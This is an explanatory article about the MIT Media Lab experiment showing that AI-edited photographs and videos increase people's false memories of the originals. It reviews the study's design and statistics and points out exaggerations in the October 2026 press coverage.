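# The MIT Media Lab study of AI-edited images and false memories

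## What was reported in October 2026 and which study it describes

In an experiment with 200 people and 24 photographs, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who look at a photograph and later see an AI-edited version of it make more mistakes about what the original showed. The participants who saw the most heavily altered material were also, on average, surer of their mistakes. In October 2026 newspapers and technology sites in at least five languages reported the experiment, some of them as if it were new, although the researchers had first made it public two years earlier.

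In psychology, a false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the experiment, counts any wrong answer to a memory question as a false memory. A participant who misremembers a bride's expression therefore has a false memory, as does someone who remembers a wedding that never took place.

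Post-event information is anything a person sees, reads or hears about an event after witnessing it, such as a news report, another witness's account or a retouched picture. When that information is wrong, people tend to remember the event less accurately, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In the MIT experiment, the event was a first look at a set of photographs, and the AI-edited versions were the post-event information.

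People also misremember photographs without AI, so an experiment like this needs a control group. The control group here saw the same unedited photographs twice, and the effect of the editing is the difference between its errors and those of the other participants.

### The authors

The paper has five authors. Pat Pataranutaporn, the first, and Pattie Maes, the last, both work at the MIT Media Lab. The group's project page, *AI-Implanted False Memories*, now lists Pataranutaporn as an assistant professor of media arts and sciences and Maes as a professor of media technology. Samantha Chan was at the Media Lab when the paper came out, and the page now lists Chan as a past member. Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok's affiliation on the paper is the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok.

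The fifth author, Elizabeth Loftus, is a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who studies memory. In a Bloomberg column, *AI Doesn't Just Lie — It Can Make You Believe It*, Flam (2025) describes Loftus's 50 years of work showing how easily people come to remember things that never happened, especially when police and prosecutors question them. In one early experiment, Loftus and a colleague, Palmer, showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on the verb used in the question. The MIT experiment follows the same plan of showing people something, misleading them about it and then testing them, but uses edited pictures instead of a loaded question.

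### From preprint to headlines

The paper first appeared in September 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript posted before a journal or conference publishes it. The Media Lab's list of press coverage includes a New Scientist article of 26 September 2024 about AI changes to photos and videos. The final version, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), came out on 25 April 2025 at CHI, a large annual conference on how people use computers, held that year in Yokohama. The final version's abstract gives the same number of participants and main results as the preprint.

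On 15 October 2026 the Washington Post ran a feature titled "Scientists are finding AI may make us remember things that never happened", and other outlets took it up within days. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (24 Канал) published *Штучний інтелект непомітно переписує людські спогади* (2026) on 16 October, working from a report in the German outlet Merkur. On 18 October the technology site Gizmodo published *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026), and the Spanish-language news site Infobae published *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que* (Montoro, 2026). On 19 October the hardware site HotHardware published *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026), and the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) retold the Washington Post feature at length in *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件*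 (2026). By 27 October HuffPost Greece had published *Μπορεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να μας δημιουργήσει αναμνήσεις για γεγονότα που δεν* (Orfanidou, 2026).

According to IT之家, researchers on AI, ethics and society were holding their annual meeting in Malmö, Sweden, that week, and many were asking what happens when AI interferes with human memory. This gave the Post a reason to write about the subject. Its feature also reported new research from outside MIT. In the most recent experiment, at Georgetown University, a faulty AI summary of an animated road accident made people less accurate about what they had seen. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) had covered that result in September.

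### Whether MIT has run a newer experiment

It is reasonable to wonder whether Maes's group had repeated the work with newer image generators, given how far they have come since 2024. Nothing points that way. The press accounts speak of 200 people, 24 photographs, a break, a second viewing and a memory test, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues report exactly that. The scenes fit as well. The coverage mentions a wedding, a city street and a race; the paper describes a wedding picture in which the editing changed a woman's expression, a picture of a runner, and a picture that gained a stop sign. (The press calls the photographs ordinary, which is a little generous, since the set also included politicians shaking hands and a portrait of a NASA astronaut.)

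The project page supports the same conclusion. In late November 2026, more than a month after the Post's feature, MIT Media Lab still listed three studies of AI and false memory there, one with photographs and two with chatbots, none newer than spring 2025. The lab may have unpublished work, and Maes may have discussed some of it with the Post, but the numbers and scenes in these reports match the listed photograph study, so they are unlikely to describe a second photograph experiment.

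IT之家's retelling makes it fairly easy to see how the experiment came to look new. It describes the photograph experiment first and gives no date for it, but it dates a study of doctors to 2025 and an essay-writing experiment to the previous year, and calls the Georgetown experiment recent. Leong then wrote of a "recent" MIT study. The Chinese site DoNews went further in *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* (2026), stating that Maes's team carried out the experiment in October 2026. According to a disclaimer under that item, an AI model generated the text.

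Readers could also mistake one group's work for that of several. The same article later cites a study in which a chatbot questioned people about a crime video and produced three times as many false memories as the control condition. The article calls it only "a study", but the description matches one of the two chatbot experiments on the Media Lab's page, which Maes and Loftus also co-wrote. That experiment supports the photograph result, but less strongly than a finding from an independent laboratory would.

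### Where the coverage departs from the paper

The commonest simplification concerns the groups. In Yildirim's article, as in most of the others, some participants saw the same photographs again and the rest saw altered versions. The paper has four groups of 50 people, because the researchers wanted to know about video as well as still pictures:

- The unedited-image group saw the original photographs a second time. This was the control group.
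- The edited-image group saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the 24 photographs.
- The unedited-video group saw short AI-generated videos made from the original photographs.
- The edited-video group saw AI-generated videos made from the edited set.

The study did include the two groups in the press version, but they made up only half of the participants. The comparison between edited and unedited photographs involved 50 people in each group, not the roughly 100 that readers would assume when told that 200 people took part, some seeing originals and some seeing alterations. The press version also leaves out the edited-video group, which had the doubling of errors reported in the paper's abstract and the highest confidence in wrong answers. Edited photographs alone also led to more errors than the control group made, though the increase was smaller. Orfanidou's article does mention altered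 video alongside altered images, and it adds that the studies took place in controlled settings.

A second discrepancy is that Montoro lists signs of climate change among the things the researchers digitally added to the photographs, as do IT之家, DoNews and 24 Канал. Pataranutaporn and colleagues instead describe removing melting ice from a picture, and wherever they mention climate change among their edits, they refer to removal. Four outlets writing in three languages are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so the error probably came from the Post's feature or an ambiguous phrase in it.

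The difference between adding and removing an object matters because an added object can lead people to "remember" something that was never in the picture, while a removal can lead them to forget or deny something that was there. Both count as false memories in the paper, but only the first resembles the planting of a memory described in the headlines. The reversal also changes the apparent politics of the example, from a photograph that hides climate damage to one that exaggerates it.

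The military example in press reports also differs from the paper, though less seriously. The reports describe soldiers inserted into a scene, while the paper lists one edit that added a military vehicle and another that removed military uniforms. That list covers nine of the 12 edits, so one of the other three may have added a soldier, and the paper does refer generally to increasing the military presence in a scene.

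Other reports overstate the result itself. Leong writes that AI is convincing people to remember events that never took place, and attributes this to reliance on AI. Participants in the photograph experiment did not rely on AI. They looked at pictures that the researchers had edited, then answered questions about details of the originals. InternetUA's *ШІ здатний змінювати спогади людей* (2026), a Ukrainian item drawn from another news agency's summary of the Post, opens by claiming that AI can change how people remember their own past. But the researchers picked copyright-free photographs that had no connection to the participants' lives.

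The same item describes participants as having "absolute" confidence in their false memories, and 24 Kanal also calls them absolutely sure. The paper reports a difference between groups in average confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and an average can rise without anyone reaching certainty. 24 Kanal also calls the testing large-scale, which is an exaggeration for four groups of 50.

The outlets above all correctly report the main finding, that people who saw edited pictures misremembered the originals more often than people who saw the originals twice. But a typical October article makes the experiment seem newer, simpler and more dramatic than it was.

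### What Maes said about the result

In the October coverage, IT之家 says that Maes was shocked when she saw her results, and Montoro says, more mildly, that they surprised her. Her best-known remark to the Post is that she considers all of this very dangerous, though the exact wording varies between outlets because it has been through several translations.

Maes was probably shocked by the size of the effect, or by the confidence that came with it, which the Chinese account stresses just before quoting her. With Loftus as a co-author, the team cannot have been surprised that misleading pictures lead to wrong answers. Researchers had produced false memories with doctored photographs long before generative AI, and the paper reviews that work. Maes's comment about danger is her judgment about where such technology could lead. The experiment measured answers to questions about 24 photographs and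 did not test effects on court testimony or voting.

Maes also supports using machines to help people remember. According to IT之家, she has worked in AI for more than 35 years and has long been interested in extending human intelligence rather than replacing it. She is motivated partly by her mother, who began to forget as she grew older who had visited the day before and what they had told her. Her mother started writing herself notes, including a reminder that her daughter would come in two weeks. Maes's group has since built several external memory aids. Two of them, Memoro and MemPal, use AI and a wearable or portable device to record parts of daily life, so that users can later ask what somebody said in a conversation or where their keys are. Early tests with older people have gone well. Her mother, now 96, has declined too far to benefit, but Maes remains very optimistic that such systems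 will help many others keep living independently.

In the paper, Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn about distorted testimony and political manipulation. They also propose that altered images might one day help people process traumatic experiences or recall a difficult period more kindly. They suggest, for example, making the weather sunny in a photograph from a gloomy day.

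## How the experiment was run, from first viewing to memory test

The experiment ran online in a single sitting. Each participant viewed 24 photographs, played a video game for two minutes, viewed a second set of pictures or clips, and then answered 24 questions about the first set. Only the second set differed between the groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the procedure and explain most of their choices in their 2024 preprint.

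### Participants and cover story

The researchers recruited 200 people living in the United States through CloudResearch, a company that finds participants for online studies. Half were women and half were men. They were 20 to 73 years old, with an average age of 38.

Each participant signed a consent form disclosing that the study might involve deception. The researchers then told participants that they would see a set of images, followed by "filtered" versions of the same images, and then give feedback on the filter. Anyone who believed this had little reason to memorize the photographs, which makes the first viewing more like ordinary browsing.

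The cover story also led participants to expect changes in the second set, and every picture in that set carried an "AI-enhanced" label, even the control group's unchanged ones. Flam points out that the false memories therefore did not depend on people mistaking AI content for real photographs.

### The first viewing

After an attention check, a question meant to catch people who click without reading, everyone had two minutes to look at the same 24 original photographs, an average of five seconds each. Participants swiped through the set as they would on Instagram, and they could go back to earlier photographs only until they finished. One person may have spent 15 seconds on the wedding and one second on the astronaut, but the preprint contains no figures on how long people spent on each photograph.

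The photographs included scenes from daily life, news pictures, and documentary or archival images. The researchers avoided anything that might damage a reputation or spread extremist ideas. They write that they chose political figures from countries with little bearing on US politics, although one memory question was whether a picture showed only one former US president.

Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Psychologists often put an unrelated task like this between two stages of a memory experiment to keep people from going over the material in their heads.

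### The edited photographs and the videos

The researchers made their 12 edits with Photoshop's AI tools. The preprint sorts nine of them by what they changed:

- **People:** they changed a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and the gender of one person in a group.
- **Surroundings:** they removed melting ice, changed the time of day in one picture and replaced the background of another.
- **Objects:** they added a military vehicle, removed military uniforms and added a stop sign.

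The preprint describes these edits as subtle, and some are. Phone camera software already makes changes like altering an expression. But changing someone's gender or turning day into night goes well beyond touching up a picture. The researchers also chose what to change in each photograph and used software to make the edits. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people see altered pictures, whoever or whatever chose the alterations, but not how often automatic photo software makes changes this large.

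The preprint later breaks down the errors by type of edit. The percentages are consistent with three questions per type, or nine in total, so the breakdown apparently leaves out the other three edited photographs.

For the two video groups, the researchers used Dream Machine, a Luma program that turns still images into video. Each clip lasted five seconds, so watching all 24 once would take two minutes, as long as the first viewing. For most photographs, the researchers let the program set the motion automatically. They added written instructions for a few that it handled badly.

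These were 2024 tools. By the end of 2025, video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 could produce clips with matching speech and sound, and image generators could change one detail of a photograph in response to a typed request. InternetUA reports, without naming a study, that scientists warn ordinary users now do about as well as chance at telling generated content from real content.

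The same experiment might produce more false memories with today's tools, but not necessarily. The participants already expected altered pictures and made mistakes anyway, so more convincing fakes might make little difference. Better video generators may also distort faces and backgrounds less by accident, which could reduce errors among people who watch videos made from unedited photographs.

### One wedding picture in four groups

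The experiment had a two-by-two design. The researchers varied whether the second set included AI-edited photographs and whether participants saw still pictures or videos, which gave four combinations. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these four groups so that differences in age, memory or attentiveness would tend to even out.

It helps to follow one photograph, the picture of a wedding, through the second viewing. The preprint describes the edit only as a change in the woman's expression. Suppose that the bride was smiling in the original and that the edit removed her smile. (If it was the other way around, the right and wrong answers below swap places and nothing else changes.)

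| | Still picture | Five-second video |
|---|---|---|
| **Original photograph** | Unedited-image group (control): the smiling bride again | Unedited-video group: a clip that starts from the smiling bride |
| **AI-edited photograph** | Edited-image group: the bride without her smile | Edited-video group: a clip that starts from the bride without her smile |

The two groups in the left-hand column saw the same wedding in the same format, with only the bride's smile changed between them. If more people in the edited-image group later get the bride's expression wrong, the edit is the likely reason.

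The researchers needed the unedited-video group, which watched videos of the original photographs, to tell whether mistakes in the edited-video group came from the edits or from the animation. A program like Dream Machine starts from one frame and has to invent the rest, so the bride might turn away or stop smiling halfway through the clip even though nobody edited the photograph. Flam's summary omits this group and instead describes one that watched videos of wholly AI-generated images.

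The same design can also show whether an edit misleads people more in a video than in a still picture, beyond any errors the animation causes by itself. Statisticians call this an interaction. The preprint does not test for one, but instead treats the four conditions as separate groups and compares them in pairs. This shows which groups made more errors, but not whether video strengthens the effect of an edit.

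The groups probably differed slightly in size, though not enough to affect the results in practice. The averages in the preprint correspond to whole numbers of errors only if the unedited-image group had 49 members and the edited-image group had 51.

### The memory test

Participants took the memory test right after the second viewing, with another attention check but no second round of Pac-Man in between. The second set of pictures was therefore freshest in their minds, and the edited groups had just seen the wrong version of half the photographs.

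Participants answered 24 questions, one for each photograph. The researchers told them that the questions were about the original images. Each question came with a copy of the photograph in which the researchers had masked the important detail, which in the wedding picture would be the bride's expression. Participants could therefore see which photograph the question was about without seeing the answer.

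The question about the wedding was "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" Participants could agree, disagree or choose "unsure". Other questions were about a sign on the street, a boat, coffee mugs on a table, and whether snow covered all the land in a picture, with no open water. The snow question presumably goes with the photograph from which the researchers removed the melting ice.

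The wording is a little ambiguous. A participant who disagrees might mean that the bride was not smiling, or only that they do not remember a smile. Participants who do not remember should choose "unsure", but some will probably disagree instead, and the scoring treats both answers alike.

The questions may also have been suggestive. Each one mentions a detail, and four of the 24 mention something military. As in Loftus and Palmer's car-accident experiment, the wording could have shaped the answers. Some participants may have "remembered" a military vehicle partly because the question mentioned it. But all four groups answered the same questions. Suggestive wording could therefore raise the number of errors in every group, but it would not explain a difference between the groups.

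The researchers guarded against people who tend to agree with everything by balancing two kinds of question. Some were about things the editing had added, where the correct answer was "disagree", and others were about things it had removed, where the correct answer was "agree". A participant who agreed every time would therefore get roughly half of these questions wrong, whichever group they were in.

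After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 (extremely lacking confidence) to 7 (extremely confident). They did this even after answering "unsure", although a 7 is hard to interpret in that case. The preprint reports the ratings for wrong, unsure and correct answers separately, so the ratings for "unsure" answers do not affect the figures for false memories.

The session ended with a questionnaire on age, gender, education, familiarity with AI filters, everyday memory problems and distrust of official information. The researchers wanted to see whether any of these made people more or less prone to errors.

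### Scoring

The researchers counted wrong answers as false memories, correct answers as non-false memories, and "unsure" answers as uncertain memories. The main results use only the 12 critical questions, the ones about photographs that had edited versions. Each participant therefore has a false-memory count between 0 and 12, and the main comparison is between the groups' average counts.

In the wedding example, if the bride was smiling in the original, a participant who says she was not is scored as having one false memory. The score is the same whether the participant saw the edited bride or saw the same smiling bride twice and wasn't paying attention. A guess also counts the same as a vivid memory of an unsmiling bride. Someone who guessed on all 12 critical questions, never choosing "unsure", would average about six false memories.

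For this reason, a participant's count means little unless it is compared with the control group's. Guesses and misread questions that are equally common in every group cancel out when the researchers compare the groups' averages. If ten more people in a group of 50 get the bride's expression wrong, that group's average rises by 0.2.

The researchers also calculated a weighted score that combines accuracy with confidence. They gave each false memory a value of -1, each uncertain one 0 and each non-false one +1, multiplied the value by the confidence rating, and added up the results. For example, wrongly disagreeing about the bride with a confidence of 6 subtracts six points, while correctly agreeing with a confidence of 3 adds three. Over the 12 critical questions, the score can range from -84, for someone who gets every answer wrong with full confidence, to +84. A low score could come from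 many hesitant errors or a few confident ones, so the weighted score cannot replace the separate figures for errors and confidence.

### The 12 untouched photographs

The researchers left 12 of the 24 photographs unedited to check that the groups were comparable. If the people in the edited-image group happened to have worse memories or be more careless, they should have made more mistakes about the unedited photographs too. If the editing was responsible, the extra mistakes should have appeared only on the critical questions.

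On the 12 untouched photographs, which served as a check, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups in false, uncertain or non-false memories, or in confidence. With about 50 people in each group, the test could have missed a small difference. But together with random assignment, the result makes it unlikely that one group had worse memories than another.

The check also tests whether seeing an altered version of one picture made people confused about the whole set, or more willing to doubt themselves. The results for the untouched photographs show no sign of such a general effect.

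The researchers edited the same 12 photographs throughout, so the results depend on those particular pictures and edits, some of which may have been unusually easy to confuse. It would have been better to vary which half of the photographs was edited, so that each one appeared edited to some people in the edited groups and untouched to others. The researchers list the small number of images as a limitation.

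### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data, which helps keep them from trying several analyses and reporting whichever gives the most striking result. Pataranutaporn and colleagues registered their plan on the website AsPredicted as number 188511. The preprint lists the plan as not yet public, to preserve anonymity during peer review, so its first readers could not compare the plan with the analysis. The abstract of the 2025 version also describes the study as preregistered.

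The preprint is inconsistent about which statistical correction it used. When researchers compare several pairs of groups, some differences will look significant by chance, so they need to correct for this. The methods section lists the Bonferroni correction for the error counts and confidence ratings, but the results section uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient. A large difference will be significant under either method, but a borderline one may be significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg.

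The analysis of the weighted score has a second inconsistency. The researchers planned to choose their statistical test according to whether the data followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. They checked this with the Shapiro–Wilk test, in which a P value below 0.05 is evidence *against* normality. For the weighted score, they report values below 0.05 but conclude that the data are normal. They then use a test suited to normal data, although their rule called for a different one. This could be a typing error, and with groups of this size the choice of test probably matters little.

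Neither problem undermines the basic design, but readers should give the word "preregistered" less weight than they would if the paper's methods and results agreed. The registered plan would show which correction the researchers had intended to use and which of the many comparisons they had planned. The preprint describes the breakdown by type of edit as exploratory, so readers should treat it as a source of ideas for later experiments.

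### Limits of the design

The first limit is the short initial viewing. Participants saw each photograph for only five seconds, so many may have barely noticed the bride's expression or missed it entirely. They would then have no firm memory for the edited picture to alter, and might rely on that picture only because they had no other information. Someone who had studied the original for a minute might be much harder to mislead. The design resembles scrolling through a news feed, as the researchers intended, but it is a poor model of an event that somebody watched closely.

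The timing is also a problem, because only minutes passed between the two viewings and the test followed immediately. In daily life, a person might see an edited version of a picture weeks after the original and be asked about it months later. Longer gaps could make people more vulnerable to false memories, because their memory of the original would have faded, but could also make the edited version easier to forget. We can't tell from this experiment which effect matters more.

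The researchers tested participants' memories of the photographs only once. They acknowledge that the study does not show how long the false memories last or whether a correction would remove them. Their chatbot experiment with the crime video included a second test after a week, according to the MIT Media Lab, so it provides some evidence about persistence.

Participants saw each edited picture in only one short session. The researchers expect repeated exposure to strengthen the effect and cite earlier memory research in support. That is plausible, but their experiment did not vary the number of exposures.

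Perhaps the most important limit is that the photographs showed strangers. The preprint opens with an illustration of a person who uses AI to make a picture from their own past look happier, and who later remembers the event that way. The experiment did not test this, because its participants had never met the bride or attended the wedding and had only the photograph to remember. A guest would also remember the speeches, the conversations and the rest of the day, which might make one altered expression less persuasive. But people return to their own photographs for years, and may keep only the edited version.

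It may also matter who edits the images. In the experiment, the researchers did, and participants did not know what had changed. People who edit their own pictures know what changed, at least at first, but the researchers suspect they may eventually forget and recommend a follow-up study. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, have since studied 12 people who edited their own photographs with a generative AI tool. They found that the editing itself became a way of remembering, with both good and bad effects. Because their study examined how people experience their memories, it did not measure how often people who edit their own photographs later misremember what the originals showed.

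## How many false memories the AI edits produced

People who saw AI-edited photographs in the second viewing got 3.8 of the 12 critical questions wrong on average, compared with 2.3 for people who saw the originals twice. People who watched videos made from the edited photographs got 4.6 wrong. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report wrong and correct answers as percentages, and the remaining answers were "unsure".

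| Group | Wrong | Correct | "Unsure" | Standard deviation of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited-image (control) | 18.9% (2.3) | 66.2% (7.9) | 15.0% (1.8) | 14.2 points |
| Unedited-video | 23.7% (2.8) | 58.2% (7.0) | 18.2% (2.2) | 18.1 points |
| Edited-image | 31.4% (3.8) | 53.9% (6.5) | 14.7% (1.8) | 16.0 points |
| Edited-video | 38.7% (4.6) | 43.8% (5.3) | 17.5% (2.1) | 18.8 points |

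The standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differed from one another, was 1.7 questions in the control group. A control participant one standard deviation above average therefore made about four errors, slightly more than the average person in the edited-image group. The groups overlap a good deal, so nobody could tell from one person's score which pictures that person had seen.

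### What "2.05 times" means

The ratio in the paper's abstract compares the edited-video group's 4.6 errors with the control group's 2.3. The control group saw nothing false, so its errors are mostly ordinary forgetting after a quick swipe through 24 photographs of strangers.

The cover story may also have added a few errors in the control group, because it led even those participants to expect altered pictures. A control participant who remembered a smiling bride could have assumed the filter had added the smile, and answered that she was not smiling in the original. If many people reasoned like that, the control group's error rate is a little too high and the study understates the effect of the edits.

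The edited videos roughly doubled the number of errors, but the total was still fairly small. The edited-video group made about 2.4 more errors than the control group out of 12 chances, or one extra error for every five edited photographs. The edited-image group made 1.5 more errors than the control group, or one for every eight edited photographs. Roughly half of the errors in the edited-video group, and 60% of those in the edited-image group, would probably have happened without any editing.

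The rates are not high for this kind of research. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* includes a conventional misinformation test in which younger adults accepted 32% of false details when they had received no misinformation about them and 58% when they had. That rise of 26 percentage points compares with 12.5 for the MIT group's edited pictures and about 20 for its edited videos. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison (for example, MIT's participants could answer "unsure"), but these results give no reason to think that AI edits distort memory more than the misinformation psychologists already used.

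### Which differences are statistically reliable

The researchers first compared all four groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks every participant by number of errors and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The result was H = 34.2, with a P value of about two in ten million, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

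They then compared the groups in pairs. The preprint gives P values for three of the six pairs, corrected for the number of comparisons. It gives no effect sizes, but Cohen's d can be calculated from its averages and standard deviations. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

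| Pair | Difference in error rate | Extra errors in 12 | Cohen's d | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and edited-video | 19.8 points | 2.4 | 1.19 | 0.00000008 |
| Control and edited-image | 12.5 points | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.00025 |
| Unedited-video and edited-video | 15.0 points | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.00006 |
| Unedited-video and edited-image | 7.7 points | 0.9 | 0.45 | none given |
| Edited-image and edited-video | 7.3 points | 0.9 | 0.42 | none given |
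| Control and unedited-video | 4.8 points | 0.6 | 0.29 | none given |

The first two rows compare the edited groups with the control group, and the third compares edited with unedited material in video form. All three effects are large. A d of 0.83 means that a randomly chosen person from the edited-image group would have made more errors than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for the edited-video group is about 80%.

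The preprint is unclear about its statistical corrections, but these three results remain significant even under the stricter Bonferroni method, which would put the largest of their P values no higher than 0.0015.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 2.2 extra errors for the edited-image group and from 1.6 to 3.2 for the edited-video group. The true ratio for videos might therefore be well below or well above 2.05.

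The P values for the last three pairs are missing, presumably because those differences did not reach significance. One of these pairs is the edited-image and edited-video groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that turning the edited images into videos further increases the number of false memories, and in the abstract they call that condition the strongest. The edited-video group did have the highest average, but the claim depends on how it compares with the edited-image group, and the preprint does not report a significant difference in wrong answers between the two.

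The other measures tend to support the researchers. The edited-video group gave 10 points fewer correct answers than the edited-image group, a significant difference (P = 0.0078). The two groups also differed on the weighted score, which combines accuracy with confidence (P = 0.03). Edited videos probably mislead people somewhat more than edited stills, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that editing misleads people at all.

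### Does video make an edit more misleading?

The researchers also animated the unedited photographs, so the averages for those images give some idea of whether video made the edits more misleading or only added errors unrelated to them.

The control group's error rate was 18.9%. Animating images without editing them raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and editing them without animating them raised it by 12.5 points. Doing both raised it by 19.8 points, more than the 17.3 points expected if the two effects simply added together.

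The leftover 2.5 points, the interaction, amount to 0.3 of a question per person. A rough 95% confidence interval for the interaction, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about -7 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with no extra effect at all, and also with a fairly substantial one. (Multiplying the ratios works just as well as adding the points. Animation multiplied errors by 1.25 and editing by 1.66, which gives 2.08 together, almost exactly what the researchers observed.)

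Animation by itself probably produced some false memories, but the evidence is weaker than for editing. The control group and the unedited-video group did not differ significantly, though that comparison uses only half of the participants. Averaging over edited and unedited material uses all of them, and shows that video adds about 6 points, or 0.7 of a question, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 11 points. Editing adds nearly 14 points by the same method, more than twice as much.

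The 12 untouched photographs provide another check on whether animation generally damages memory. The researchers made clips from the whole set, so both video groups presumably saw these photographs in motion too. If animation did damage memory, those groups should have made more errors about them. The four groups did not differ significantly in wrong answers (H = 1.4, P = 0.72), correct answers (P = 0.92) or "unsure" answers (P = 0.58).

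That counts against a general effect of animation, though not decisively. A test of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.7 of a question. The critical questions also concerned expressions, people and lighting, which a 2024 video generator may have been more likely to alter by accident than the subjects of the other questions. The preprint gives no averages for the untouched photographs, so readers cannot see whether the video groups leaned towards more errors there, or whether the 12 critical questions were harder than the other 12 to begin with.

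### From correct answers to wrong ones

People who saw two conflicting versions of a picture did not answer "unsure" noticeably more often, though they might reasonably have become less sure which version came first. The share of "unsure" answers was between about 15% and 18% in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

Nearly all the extra wrong answers replaced correct ones. Compared with the control group, the edited-image group gave 1.5 more wrong answers and 1.5 fewer correct ones, and the edited-video group gave 2.4 more wrong answers and 2.7 fewer correct ones. Participants could give a noncommittal answer, but they did not do so more often when the pictures had misled them.

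On the questions that people were willing to answer with "agree" or "disagree", control participants were right 78% of the time. The edited-image group was right 63% of the time and the edited-video group 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The 53% average may well combine questions that nearly everybody got right with others that most people got wrong, but the preprint does not give the results for individual photographs needed to check this.

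The weighted score shows the same decline. Out of a possible 84 points, the control group averaged 32.1, the unedited-video group 24.8, the edited-image group 15.8 and the edited-video group 3.0. In that last group, errors weighted by confidence nearly cancelled out the correct answers.

### Daily life, news and documentary photographs

The researchers sorted the 12 critical photographs into three categories of four: daily life, news, and documentary or archival pictures. In all three categories, errors rose from the control group to the edited-video group, and the differences between groups were significant. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on the kind of picture.

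The result makes it unlikely that one unusual category produced the whole effect. But the evidence was weaker for daily-life scenes (H = 12.9, P = 0.005) than for news (H = 27.7) or documentary pictures (H = 23.6). Daily-life scenes are the pictures in the study most like the photographs on people's phones. With only four pictures of each kind, though, the gap could come from the particular edits the researchers made, so it doesn't establish that everyday photographs are safer.

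### Changes to people, objects and surroundings

The exploratory breakdown by type of edit is more informative, although it has only three photographs per type and no significance tests. The first three rows below give error rates from the preprint. The last row covers the three critical photographs that the breakdown leaves out, and its figures are each group's total errors minus the errors in the first three rows.

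| What the edit changed | Control | Unedited-video | Edited-image | Edited-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| Remaining three photographs | 31.3% | 36.0% | 37.9% | 39.3% |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that edits to surroundings had the largest relative effect, with 2.2 times as many false memories in the edited-video group as in the control group. But their own percentages show a rise from 9.5% to 33.3%, which is 3.5 times. A ratio of 2.2 would also make surroundings the least affected type, since the same comparison gives ratios of 2.4 for errors about people and 2.3 for errors about objects. The 2.2 figure matches the rise for edits to people in still pictures, from 19.0% to 41.8%, so somebody may have copied it from the wrong place.

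The corrected ratio supports the researchers' ranking, but it is less impressive than it looks. The control group found the questions about surroundings easy and gave only 14 wrong answers to them in total, compared with 50 in the edited-video group. Because 14 is such a small number, a few more mistakes in the control group would have lowered the ratio sharply.

Measured in percentage points, edits to people had the largest effect. In still pictures, they raised the error rate by 23 points, compared with 15 for edits to surroundings and 5 for edits to objects. These figures fit the preprint's introduction, where the researchers say that edits to people had the most pronounced effect. They fit less well with a passage in the discussion, where the researchers suggest that details about people are harder to recall but less susceptible to additional distortion by AI.

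Edits to objects had a different pattern of effects from the other edits. In still pictures they made a difference of only 5 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. In videos they raised errors to 36.7%, from 18.7% among people who watched the unedited versions. This is the only type of edit whose effect video seems to have strengthened, beyond the errors that video causes by itself. The effect could be real, if a military vehicle that drives through a scene is more memorable than a parked one, or it could be peculiar to the three pictures used.

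Two of the three object edits added something to the image: a military vehicle and a stop sign. Additions are the kind of edit that most resembles planting a memory, but in still pictures, object edits as a group had the weakest effect in the table. The preprint does not report additions and removals separately, so it is unclear whether additions had a stronger effect than removals.

Even people who saw the remaining three photographs unchanged got 31% of the answers wrong, about twice the control group's rate on the other nine. Editing raised that only to 38% in stills and 39% in videos. Perhaps the questions were unclear or the details easy to miss. Without these three photographs, the error rate would be 14.7% in the control group, 29.2% with edited pictures and 38.4% with edited videos, and the headline ratio would be 2.6 instead of 2.05.

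The researchers were right to keep all 12 photographs in the main analysis, and 2.6 is not necessarily the true figure. But changing a quarter of the photographs changes the result a lot, so 2.05 should not be taken as a constant effect of AI editing on memory. The significance tests account for chance differences in who took part, but not in which photographs and edits the researchers picked.

### Age and other differences between participants

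The researchers also looked for traits that predict how many false memories a person has. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each trait while holding the others constant. Age was the only clear predictor, and each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false memories (P = 0.010).

The model would predict about 0.9 more errors for a 25-year-old than for a 55-year-old. That is about 60% of the 1.5 errors added by seeing edited instead of unedited still pictures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call the age effect small and warn against overstating it, but their figure is for a single year of age, and the effect is not small over 30 years.

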